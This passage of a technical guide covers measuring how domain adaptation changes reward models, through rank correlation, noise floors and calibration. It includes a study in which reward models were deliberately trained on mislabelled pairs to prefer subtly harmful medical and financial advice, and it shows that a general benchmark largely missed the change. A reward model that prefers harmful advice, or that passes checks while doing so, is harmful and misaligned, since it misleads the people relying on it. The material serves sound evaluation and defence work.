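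$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 200}{40 \times 1599} = 0.98$$

Both figures suggest close agreement, but the adapted model now ranks the worst answer to every prompt first. Tau within each prompt is −1.

A larger panel makes this worse. On the 500-prompt panel described earlier, pooled tau would be 0.997 even if all 3,000 within-prompt pairs had flipped. This extreme case is artificial, but an adapted model starts from the base reward model's weights and may well keep much of its pattern of prompt offsets. If it does, pooled agreement will look high regardless of how the rankings within prompts change.

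Pooled tau can also understate agreement within prompts. If training scrambled the ten prompts' offsets but preserved the order within each prompt, about half of the 720 cross-prompt pairs would be discordant. Pooled tau would then be about 60/780, or 0.08, even though best-of-n selection would return the same answers.

The remedy is to compute tau, rho and rank-biased overlap for each prompt and then average over prompts. A plain average gives each prompt equal weight, while pooling all the within-prompt pairs gives more weight to prompts with more responses. The plain average is usually the better choice, since the number of responses is a poor indicator of how much a prompt matters.

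A confidence interval should come from resampling prompts. The team draws 500 prompts with replacement from its 500, recomputes the average, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. Resampling individual pairs would make the interval too narrow, because one answer that moves from first place to last flips three pairs at once.

If the average tau is 0.8 and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.4, the interval is about ±0.035, but treating the 3,000 pairs as independent would give only ±0.021.

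### Short lists and near-ties

With four responses, tau can take only seven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of a third, and with two it can only be −1 or 1. Tau from a single prompt is therefore very weak evidence of how well the two models agree. Of the 24 possible orders of four responses, four have a tau of 0.67 or more, so a random order would match the base order at least that well one time in six. Averages over hundreds of prompts don't have this problem. More responses per prompt help when examining prompts individually, since eight responses give 28 pairs instead of six.

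Near-ties are a harder problem, because tau gives every pair the same weight. If two answers say the same thing in slightly different words and the base reward model separates them by 0.05, reversing their order lowers tau as much as reversing the full method and the carpet instructions. The effect can be large. In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which describes a reward model for robots, tau differs widely between expert and random movements, and the paper notes that the order depends on much smaller reward differences when movements are random.

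It is better to drop a pair as a near-tie only if its margin is small under both reward models. Filtering on the base margin alone would hide real changes, where the base model scored two answers equally and the adapted model scores one much higher. Each margin should be measured against that model's own spread, or compression will make every adapted margin look small. In the wine-stain example, A leads B by 0.59 standard deviations under the base model and trails it by 0.52 under the adapted one, so this flip isn't a near-tie. Reporting tau both with and without near-ties shows how much of the disagreement they cause.

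### The noise floor

An average tau of 0.8 between the base reward model and the medical one could reflect a serious change or only the ordinary variation between training runs. Interpreting it requires knowing the *noise floor*, which is the amount of disagreement to expect from causes other than the domain data.

Numerical error is the easiest cause to measure. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports a test in which a language model scored the options in 225 multiple-choice questions. Processing eight texts at a time instead of one changed the option scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, and changed five or six answers, depending on the method. Repeating a run with the same batch size reproduced the scores exactly. Scoring the panel twice with the same batch size could therefore miss this error, so the second pass should use a different one.

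Higher precision removes most of it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that the smallest numerical disturbances in a language model's outputs were eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, and 8,192 times larger in float16 than at 32 bits. A panel of 2,000 responses is small enough to score at 32 bits.

Numerical error reverses the order of a pair only if it exceeds the margin between the two scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) makes this point about a language model's choice between its top two words. Error reverses pairs more easily when margins are compressed, so the check has to cover the adapted model too.

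Random seeds usually matter more. A seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance of the preferred answer's score was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the type of prompt. Much of this variation cancelled out in the margins, whose mean variance was 2.37 on chat prompts, 1.56 on safety prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. The flip rate can't be calculated from these variances alone, because it also depends on how wide the margins are, but they are a good reason to measure the floor separately for each type of prompt.

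Even the scalar head can be a source of noise. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a similar set of ten reward models in which only the heads were trained. The variance of their scores still ranged from 3 to 14.

To measure the seed's effect, the team can repeat the medical adaptation with different seeds and compare the resulting models with each other. Five runs give ten pairs to compare, and they take little compute with LoRA and a small dataset. If the adapted models have an average tau of 0.98 with each other and 0.8 with the base reward model, the training has changed the order consistently across runs.

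Comparing two siblings involves noise from two training runs, while comparing the base reward model with one adapted model involves noise from only one. If the noise in each run is independent, small and equal in size, the flip rate is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the total noise in the comparison. Seed noise alone would then make the adapted model flip about 1/√2 as many pairs against the base as siblings flip against each other. For example, siblings with a tau of 0.90 flip 5% of pairs, so seed noise alone would flip about 3.5% in the main comparison, giving a tau of 0.93. If the base model instead agrees with the siblings as well as they agree with each other, the same assumptions would imply that seed noise and the shared effect of training contribute about equally.

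The shared effect may still come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the medical data, so a control adapter trained on harmless general data is also useful.

Rewording a prompt can also change the ranking. Zhou and Li paraphrased each prompt in their benchmark, *RMGAP*, twice and checked whether a reward model ranked the four answers identically for all three versions. The model with 70% pairwise accuracy did so in only 58% of cases. When the three rankings aren't all the same, at least two of the three pairs of rankings differ, and each differing pair has a tau of at most 0.67. The model's average tau with itself across the versions was therefore at most 0.91. The answers in *RMGAP* differ mainly in style, so this is probably a harder test than most panels, but it shows that some flips between two models may be no more meaningful than those caused by rephrasing a question.

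### How closely other reward models agree

Published figures give a rough sense of scale. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. On each of the two tasks with preference data, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 reward models of each size was less than one percentage point. The paper reports top-choice agreement, which, with only two candidates, equals one minus the flip rate and so converts directly into tau.

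*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models at step 4,000 of 9,578 with the same models at the end of training. Christian and colleagues also had their ten public models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts by greatness. They compared these rankings with each other and with a ranking based on 1.8 million votes by internet users.

| Comparison | Source | Tau | Flip rate |
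|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | Eisenstein and colleagues | 0.72–0.81 | 10–14% |
| Different pretraining seed | Eisenstein and colleagues | 0.56–0.62 | 19–22% |
| Step 4,000 and the end of the same run | *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* | about 0.75–0.85 | about 8–13% |
| Pairs of public reward models | Christian and colleagues | 0.55 | about 23% |
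| Public reward models and human votes | Christian and colleagues | 0.29 | about 36% |

A tau of 0.8 between a base reward model and its adapted version would be near the top of the range for models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed, and would show much closer agreement than two public reward models do. But these figures can't replace a team's own noise floor. The T5 models learned preferences from scratch, whereas an adapted model starts as a trained reward model and may be trained on only 1,000 new pairs, so adapted models that differ only in seed probably agree more closely. The last three rows come from single words and short phrases, which are quite unlike full answers.

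Agreement also depends on the source of the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against one reward model and, at intervals, had pairs of reward models rank five of its summaries per prompt. Spearman's rho between the reward models fell as training went on, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the starting language model was weak. The team should therefore measure the noise floor on the same panel as the main comparison.

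### Rank correlation and downstream results

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train copies of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models. The reward models' Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relation to how well the trained models performed, which seems to count against these statistics. Pairwise accuracy was the best predictor of performance.

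Their correlations, however, compared rankings of 20 language models, not rankings of the answers to a prompt. Each reward model judged 16,038 pairs of answers from these language models, and the researchers compared the ranking its judgments produced with the ranking from human votes. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in such a ranking. One reward model agreed with people on only 67% of pairs, yet its ranking had a rho of 0.93 with the human one.

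Tau within a prompt is much closer to the measure that did well, since without ties it is pairwise agreement on a different scale. The result still supports using tau only indirectly, because Frick and colleagues measured agreement with human preferences, while the shared panel measures agreement with the base reward model. They also tested only one starting language model and one training method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), which in their set-up learned from pairs chosen by rank and never used the size of the margins.

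They also found that a reward model's results on its weakest types of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average did. The lowest tau among the panel's categories is therefore worth reporting alongside the overall average.

Later studies disagree about how well even accuracy predicts results. *RewardBench 2* found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted performance in best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that verdict accuracy was only weakly related to results after training. A score that also took the reasoning into account predicted those results much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses Spearman's rho differently, to compare how reward models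 rank on a benchmark with how they rank after best-of-n selection or PPO training.

None of these studies tests whether a low tau with the base reward model predicts a worse language model. A high tau doesn't rule out a worse language model, because tau ignores the spread of a reward model's scores within a prompt, and *RewardBench 2* cites evidence that this spread affects reinforcement learning.

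## Calibration: what happens to the model's implied confidence

Two reward models can order every pair the same way and still differ greatly in how sure they are. A model's *implied probability* that people would prefer one answer to another is the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(margin). A single answer's score implies no probability, so uses such as safety gating, which need a confidence for one answer, require a separate calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. For the wine-stain answers, the implied probabilities are:

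| Pair | Base margin | Implied probability | Adapted margin | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88% | −0.4 | 40% |
| A over C | 5 | 99.3% | 0.8 | 69% |
| A over D | 9 | 99.99% | 1.6 | 83% |
| B over C | 3 | 95% | 1.2 | 77% |
| B over D | 7 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 88% |
| C over D | 4 | 98% | 0.8 | 69% |

Both models rank C above D, so the pair counts as full agreement in Kendall's tau. But the margin has shrunk from 4 to 0.8, which lowers the odds on C from 55:1 to about 2:1.

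### Three meanings of "calibrated"

In the ordinary sense, a reward model is calibrated if its implied probabilities match how often people agree with it. For example, when it implies an 80% chance that people will prefer the higher-scored answer, they should prefer that answer in 80% of such pairs. Checking this requires preference labels on general-domain pairs, which the shared panel doesn't include.

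The panel does give the gap between the two models' implied probabilities, which averages 26 percentage points in absolute value over the six wine-stain pairs. Prompt offsets don't affect this average, but it mixes compression with changes of order and is barely sensitive to changes among very wide margins. For example, a margin that falls from 9 to 5 lowers the implied probability by less than one percentage point. A large gap also doesn't prove that either model is miscalibrated. A model that implies 50% for every pair is calibrated, though useless, and a much sharper model can be calibrated on the same pairs.

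*InfAlign* (Balashankar et al.) uses the word differently, calling a score calibrated if it equals the response's quantile among responses to the same prompt. Margin compression preserves order, so it does not change quantiles. If the four wine-stain answers serve as the sample, A and B exchange quantiles because their order swaps, but C stays at 0.375 and D at 0.125, even though the implied probability for that pair fell from 98% to 69%.

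*InfAlign* describes a reward model as miscalibrated because its scores, for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, did not match their ranks. This mismatch is not evidence of overconfidence or underconfidence. Estimating quantiles also requires many responses per prompt. By the paper's error bound, 100 samples put every estimated quantile within 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability, but with four samples the bound is 0.68, which is too wide to be useful.

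### When smaller margins mean underconfidence

The adapted model's smaller margins make it underconfident only if it is more accurate than they imply. A margin of 0.8, for example, implies 69% confidence. If people agree with the model's order on 95% of the pairs with that margin, it is underconfident by 26 percentage points. If they agree on 69%, it is calibrated, and the smaller margins correctly reflect a loss of accuracy. If they agree on only 60%, it is overconfident despite its smaller margins.

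Compression can improve calibration if the base reward model was overconfident. Balashankar and colleagues cite earlier findings that human raters often agree less than 77% of the time on three common preference tasks. An implied confidence of 98% for typical pairs from such tasks would be far too high.

Published reward models vary in how well calibrated they are before domain adaptation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plotted accuracy against the score difference and compared it with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, found that smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50%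 but were slightly overconfident when they gave probabilities further from it.

In Puri and Prakash's medical experiment, the sound answer still led by an average of 3 points after a twelvefold compression. A lead of that size implies 95% confidence, while the model was right in about nine pairs out of ten. Pairs with narrower leads bring the average implied probability below 95%, but the experiment still doesn't clearly show underconfidence.

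### Expected calibration error, Brier score and log loss

The most familiar measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts pairs into M bins by implied probability and compares each bin's average with what people chose:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\big|$$

Here n is the total number of pairs, n_m is the number of pairs in bin m, conf_m is the average implied probability in that bin, and acc_m is the share of its pairs in which people preferred the answer listed first.

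If a file of preference pairs always lists the labelled winner first, acc_m is 100% in every bin and the result is meaningless. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels, which makes a plot of acc_m against conf_m symmetric about its centre. An overconfident model gives a line flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident one gives an S-shaped curve.

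The other two measures need no bins. Let p be the implied probability of the answer that people preferred. The *Brier score* is the average of (1 − p)², and *log loss* is the average of −log p, which reward model training minimises. Lower is better for both. Each row of the table except the last describes a hypothetical model whose margins are all the same size and whose ranking matches people's on 90% of pairs. In the last row, the model gives both answers in every pair the same score.

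| Margin | Implied probability | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.08 | 0.097 | 0.42 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.134 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The model that ties everything has a perfect ECE, and only the Brier score and log loss penalize it. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is biased upwards in small samples. In a bin of 50 pairs with a true rate of 70%, chance alone moves the observed share by about 5 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore treats ECE as secondary to the Brier score and log loss. It also warns that pooling domains can hide opposite errors. If a model implies 80% and is right in 90% of cooking pairs but 70% of coding pairs, a bin with equal numbers of each looks perfectly calibrated.

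The Brier score and log loss combine calibration with accuracy, so a worse figure for the adapted model doesn't show which of the two declined. Log loss is also very sensitive to confident errors. If an annotator marks D as better than A by mistake, the base reward model's loss on that pair is 9.0, as much as the total for 71 correctly ordered pairs with a margin of 2. The adapted model's loss is only 1.8. A few wrong labels could therefore make the adapted model, with its compressed margins, look better than the base model. The Brier score is less sensitive to such errors because no pair can contribute more than 1.

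### Fitting a temperature

The simplest correction divides every margin by one positive number, the *temperature* T:

$$p_T(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x, y) - r(x, y')}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Practitioners usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled pairs, although *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) mentions the Brier score as an alternative. Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017, and according to *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024), it is competitive with more complex methods on neural networks.

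The fitted temperature T indicates whether compression has left the model underconfident. If all margins are 0.8, log loss is lowest when 0.8/T equals the log odds that the model is right. If people agree with 90% of its choices, the log odds are 2.2 and T is 0.36, so the margins need widening. With 69% agreement, T is 1, and with 60%, it is about 2.

The labelled pairs should be a random sample of general-domain pairs, because the models' accuracy on pairs where they disagree is unlikely to be typical. Test pairs should come from different prompts. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted one temperature per reward model on 11,026 pairs and tested it on another 11,535, but far fewer can be enough. If all margins are equal and the model is right 88% of the time, 300 labels determine the temperature T to within about 17%, with 95% confidence. With 16 labels, the uncertainty is about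 75%.

Each model needs its own temperature, since the base reward model may be miscalibrated too. A team without labels could choose T so that the adapted margins match the base margins in size. In the example, T would be near the slope of 0.21. This method only reproduces the base model's confidence, including any errors in it.

Temperature scaling can correct only the scale of the reward margins. It cannot undo a flip, and a temperature below 1 increases the model's implied confidence in the flipped preference. At T = 0.2, A's margin over B goes from −0.4 to −2, and A's implied chance of winning falls from 40% to 12%.

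A single temperature also fails when compression differs between domains. Suppose the base reward model is right on 88% of pairs with a margin of 2, which matches the probability that margin implies. Adaptation then shrinks these margins to 1 for cooking and 0.2 for coding without affecting accuracy. With equal numbers of cooking and coding pairs, a temperature of 0.38 minimizes log loss, but the implied probabilities are then 93% for cooking and 63% for coding, when both should be 88%. Separate temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1 would fix this, but fitting them requires labels for each domain.

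Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction that fits a rising step function from raw scores to probabilities, so it can handle distortions that vary with the size of the margin. But it still cannot reverse the order of two scores, and it gives a margin of 0.8 the same probability whether the prompt was about cooking or coding.

### Carrying a correction to another domain

A team that adapted its model to medicine will already have medical preference labels and might hope to fit the temperature on those. Afrin and Shihab ran the closest test of this idea, although they studied *LLM judges*, which are general language models prompted to grade answers. Each of 13 judges scored the correctness of answers from 0 to 1 in eight domains, including mathematics, summarisation and code. The researchers fitted a correction on one domain and applied it to another, for a total of 1,176 transfers.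 Each domain had only 40 questions.

These are the results for the main set of eight judges and 448 transfers:

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all other domains together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

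Platt scaling multiplies the score's log-odds by one number and adds another. The paper's summary compares 9% for temperature scaling with local labels to 34% for Platt scaling with labels from another domain, so both the method and the source of the labels differ. With temperature scaling in both cases, the figures are 9% and 13%, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The better reason to prefer local labels is that 16 of them did at least as well as 24 from another domain.

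Platt scaling's poor results matter less for reward models, because there it reduces to temperature scaling. Swapping the two answers in a pair must turn a probability of p into 1 − p, so the constant that Platt scaling adds must be zero.

The judges were also so badly calibrated that almost any correction would help. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give. With four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. Such a correction can help a decent reward model less and harm it more.

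Afrin and Shihab also tested a shortcut for predicting whether a correction would transfer, which was to compare the share of correct answers in the two domains. The correlation between the size of this gap and the correction's performance was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. It was only 0.09 when a different language model had written the answers.

The proof that labels are necessary applies directly to the shared panel. Two domains can look identical without labels even if a certain score means a 25% chance of being right in one and a 75% chance in the other. Any method that doesn't use labels must assign both the same probability, so it is wrong by at least 25 points in one of them.

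Better probabilities did not guarantee better decisions either. With the acceptance threshold fixed at 0.5, Platt scaling cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision cost from 0.51 to 0.73. Anyone who recalibrates a model therefore has to reconsider its thresholds. Afrin and Shihab caution that pairwise preferences need their own calibration targets, so their figures are at best a rough guide to reward models. The figures still support labelling a few general prompts over reusing the medical labels.

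### Miscalibration and reinforcement learning

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* that calibration affects training. Their reward models judge whether a coding agent has fixed a software bug, scoring each attempt by the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no". Two of these models improved best-of-n selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but in reinforcement learning one produced steady progress and the other led to a collapse. The model behind the collapse had about three times the calibration error, and it was also worse at scoring successful attempts above failed ones.

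Their explanation starts from the training update, which makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward r. Ideally the reward would be c, equal to 1 if the attempt fixed the bug and 0 if not. They write the resulting bias in the average update as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\big(r(\tau) - \mathbb{E}[c \mid r(\tau)]\big)\big]$$

where τ is an attempt and π_θ is the language model with weights θ. The term in brackets is the calibration error at that score, so the bias vanishes if the reward model is calibrated.

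The argument needs a further assumption. A reward model that gave every attempt the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but the average update would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. Shum and colleagues also claim that miscalibration always makes updates noisier, which is false. For example, a score equal to half the true chance of success is badly calibrated, yet its updates vary less than those from the correct score.

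An agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model scored 12.0 on the SWE-bench Live benchmark, compared with 20.4 for one trained with *SWE-RM*, and 15.0 on Terminal Bench, compared with 31.3. But the poorly calibrated reward model had learned from 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000 and was also worse at telling good attempts from bad, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of calibration.

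Uniform underconfidence only shrinks the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores, and retuning the KL penalty or standardising the scores corrects for this. The smaller scale matters more when training adds the score to another reward. *SWE-RM* got its best results by adding the score to a unit-test reward of 1 for a fixed bug, 0 for a failed attempt and −0.5 for an unfinished one. Compressed scores would lose most of their influence on such a sum, and standardising the sum would not restore it.

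## What a shared panel reveals and what it misses

A fall in tau or a large loss of margin may not matter to the people who use a reward model. Testing whether these measures detect harmful changes requires a model known to have become worse, and Puri and Prakash trained several. They studied reward models that learned to prefer dangerous advice, and the politeness experiment mentioned earlier as an example of margin compression was their harmless control.

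### Reward models that prefer bad advice

The study started with two general reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. The Llama-based model ranks first in the table of top models in *RewardBench 2*. Puri and Prakash used rank-32 LoRA to make three adapted versions of each model, training each version on 1,000 preference pairs. For the medical and financial versions, every pair contained one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer, with the harmful answer labeled as better. The third version, a control, used the politeness data, in which neither answer was harmful.

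The harmful answers could be subtle. In one financial pair, a 27-year-old with $11,000 of credit card debt has just started a job where the employer matches pension contributions. The sound answer recommends contributing enough to get the full match before paying down the card. The harmful one recommends postponing contributions, citing a cost comparison that is wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

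A different language model wrote the test pairs, so the results can't come from an adapted model recognising the writing style of its training data. Both base reward models scored the sound answer higher in all 799 pairs. Every pair in which an adapted model prefers the harmful answer is therefore a flip. These are the results for the Llama-based model:

| Version | Sound answer's mean lead | Standard deviation | Harmful answer preferred | Tau with base |
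|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.06 | 13.31 | 0% | – |
| Politeness control | 2.98 | 2.26 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| Medical | −2.63 | 2.26 | 87.6% | −0.75 |
| Financial | −3.56 | 2.06 | 97.6% | −0.95 |

The paper also gives 95.5% for the financial version in places, but its figures for the eight domains average 97.6%. The Qwen-based model gave similar results, with 7.3% for the control, 91.5% for the medical version and 95.7% for the financial one.

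The preference for harmful answers extended far beyond the training domain. The financial version preferred the harmful answer in at least 90% of pairs in every domain, including home repairs and relationships. The medical version did so in at least 83% of pairs in every domain except relationships, where it did so in 55%. No plausible noise floor would explain a tau of −0.75, so a team with these prompts in its panel would have immediately seen a drastic change, even without labels.

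### Why compression is a poor sign of harm

The average margin is about 3 points in all three adapted models, whichever answer scores higher. A team that looked only at margin size could not have distinguished the politeness control from the models that prefer harmful advice.

The geometry of the scores explains why the two cases look so similar. A score is the product of the scalar head w and the final activation h, which can also be written as

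$$r = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\alpha$$

where α is the angle between them. In the Llama-based model, the head has a length of about 0.99 and a typical activation a length of about 145, and fine-tuning barely changed either. The score is therefore about 144 × cos α, and nearly all of the change comes from the angle.

| Version | Angle, sound answers | Angle, harmful answers | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
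|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30 | −7 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0 | −3 |
| Medical | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0 | 3 |

Both kinds of training moved the two groups of answers close to a right angle with the head, where scores are near zero. A difference of about two degrees then determined whether sound or harmful answers scored higher. Puri and Prakash call this compression procedural, meaning it comes from narrow fine-tuning itself. It appeared in all eight of their fine-tuned models, including two they trained in full instead of with LoRA.

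The control did more than rescale the scores, however. Its mean margin was 12.4 times smaller than the base reward model's. Dividing every margin by 12.4 would have reduced the standard deviation to 1.07 and flipped no pairs. The standard deviation was 2.26, so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation fell from 2.8 to 1.3. If the margins follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.3 puts between 9% and 10% of them below zero, which matches the observed share.

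Some of these flips probably come from the control data. The politer answers were 29% longer than the others and contained 37% more hedging words. In 41% of the pairs, the politer answer had an exclamation mark and the other had none. The harmful answers in the test set also hedged more than the sound ones, with 3.4 hedging words per answer against 2.6. The correlation between the margin and the difference in hedging was 0.07 in the base reward model and 0.26 in the control. The politer answers also tended to be vaguer, and the harmful test answers tended to be more reassuring. A team that treated this control as pure noise would therefore set its noise floor too high.

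The same control did come close to a pure rescaling on 800 other pairs, which Puri and Prakash built from eight open-ended questions that Jan Betley and colleagues had used to study language models. The control's mean margin shrank about fivefold on these pairs, but the ratio of mean to standard deviation rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6. It preferred the harmful answer in 0.1% of pairs, compared with 0.5% for the base reward model.

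The result also depends on which checkpoint is tested. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the medical version still preferred the sound answer by an average of 8.3 points and had flipped only 8.1% of the test pairs, fewer than the finished control. A panel run at that point would have made the adaptation look harmless. Because a good result from an earlier checkpoint is weak evidence about the final model, the team should run the panel on the exact model it plans to use.

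### What a general benchmark registered

Puri and Prakash also ran the harmful versions on *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four. Questions in the sixth, Ties, have several equally good answers, as with a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the correct ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six categories.

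| Category | Prompts | Base | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.4 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 65.3 | 53.4 | 55.6 |
| Maths | 183 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.3 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Ties | 102 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 81.3 |
| Overall | 1,865 | 83.8 | 78.5 | 79.0 |

A model that prefers harmful advice nearly every time lost only about five points on the benchmark. Both harmful versions still scored above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9, so someone choosing among the three by overall score would have picked a harmful one. The benchmark also ranked the harmful versions in the wrong order for advice, placing the medical version slightly below the financial one even though the financial version flipped more of the advice pairs.

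The category scores are more informative than the average. The medical version scored 11.0 points lower than the base reward model on safety and 11.9 points lower on precise instruction following. The base model had been particularly strong in the second category, where *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developer's own paper, reports that all earlier reward models scored below 50. A small gain in Ties, which counts for a sixth of the average despite having only 102 prompts, partly offsets the losses elsewhere. Without Ties, the medical version's average falls by 6.9 points instead of 5.3.

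It is hard to know how serious a five-point drop is. The benchmark's own leaderboard gives the unmodified Llama-based model 84.1 rather than 83.8, so differences between evaluation set-ups can't explain the drop. But Puri and Prakash don't report the control's accuracy on this benchmark, and a harmless adaptation might also lose several points. Evidence on downstream use doesn't show that such a drop is harmful either. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results when used to train language models with PPO, provided the reward model suited the language model and its training prompts.

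The benchmark missed most of the change because its Safety category tests whether a reward model correctly favours refusal or compliance when a request is risky. The questions in the advice pairs are innocent and give no reason to refuse, and the harm is in the content of a helpful-sounding answer. Puri and Prakash conclude that their models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. They also note that picking the best of four answers isn't directly comparable with picking the better of two.

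The open-ended questions fall in between. The next table shows the share of pairs in which each version of the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer.

| Test pairs | Control | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Seven other kinds of advice | 8% | 86% | 97% |
| Eight open-ended questions | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |

Even among the eight open-ended questions, results varied widely. On a question about a husband, the medical version scored the harmful answer higher in 69% of pairs and the financial version in 90%. On a question about historical figures, the shares were 0% and 3%, so a panel made up only of questions like that one would have made both models look safe.

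Running the benchmark's prompts as a shared panel would provide more information than accuracy does. Outside Ties, there are 1,763 prompts with four answers each, which gives 10,578 pairs, but accuracy uses only the three pairs per prompt that include the correct answer. Puri and Prakash also plotted the raw scores. The amount of compression revealed little by itself, but comparing it with the control in each category correctly pointed to Safety. There, the harmful versions of the Llama-based model compressed the scores 1.36 and 1.51 times as much as the control did. In the other categories, the factor was between 0.97 and 1.23.

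Language models can have the same problem. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned small language models on new facts and found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely moved, while performance collapsed on benchmarks that required the models to write answers. In both studies, a standard test was reassuring because it measured something that training had changed little.

### How far these results carry over

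Most set-ups were run only once. But Puri and Prakash repeated one with 1,500 pairs and saw the same compression and reversal, and all five harmful adaptations reversed most of the advice pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Small differences, such as 9.5% for one control and 7.3% for the other, may be due to chance.

The developer of both reward models may have trained them in a way that makes them unusually easy to change. The training and test pairs are synthetic. Different language models wrote them, but through a similar process, and both sets contain the same kind of harm. Most importantly, every label in the harmful training data was wrong. A medical dataset labeled in good faith might contain a few wrong labels, and the study doesn't show how many would cause a reversal.

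The same pairs had a weaker effect on the underlying language models. Before DPO, the Llama model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability in 25% of pairs. This share rose to 67% after DPO on the medical data and 71% after DPO on the financial data. For the Qwen model, it rose from 22.5% to only about 30%. The comparison is rough because a language model's probability for a text doesn't measure the text's quality, but it suggests that testing the underlying language model cannot replace testing the reward model.

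Nobody trained a language model against the reversed reward models, so the harm to users remains an inference. *RLMR* (2025) gives a milder example of a specialist reward model's effect on a language model. Training with a writing reward model alone improved writing quality from 6.14 to 6.35 but lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 83.4% to 80.4%. On ComplexBench, a similar test, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 68.4%. The reward model may have given too little reward for following instructions, which can happen without it becoming worse at anything.

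### Reward models adapted for ordinary purposes

Teams that adapt reward models in good faith also see general performance fall. Cheng and colleagues measured this in 2023, using the three-stage training described earlier. As they tuned their models to academic, business, entertainment or literary preferences, accuracy on a general test of helpfulness and harmlessness declined. Some decline was to be expected, because each model learned to favour its own domain's answers. Reward models built on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already trained to follow instructions, lost general accuracy faster than those built on LLaMA itself.

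Adding a language-modelling loss to the domain stage reduced the decline:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the added term is the usual next-word prediction loss, applied to the prompt and the preferred answer. With μ = 1, the models kept more of their general accuracy but became noticeably worse in their own domain. With μ = 0.1, they kept much of that benefit, and average accuracy across the four domains only fell from 83.1% to 82.9%. More varied data in the general stage also helped, but lowered domain accuracy by about one point. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the best value of μ is probably different today.

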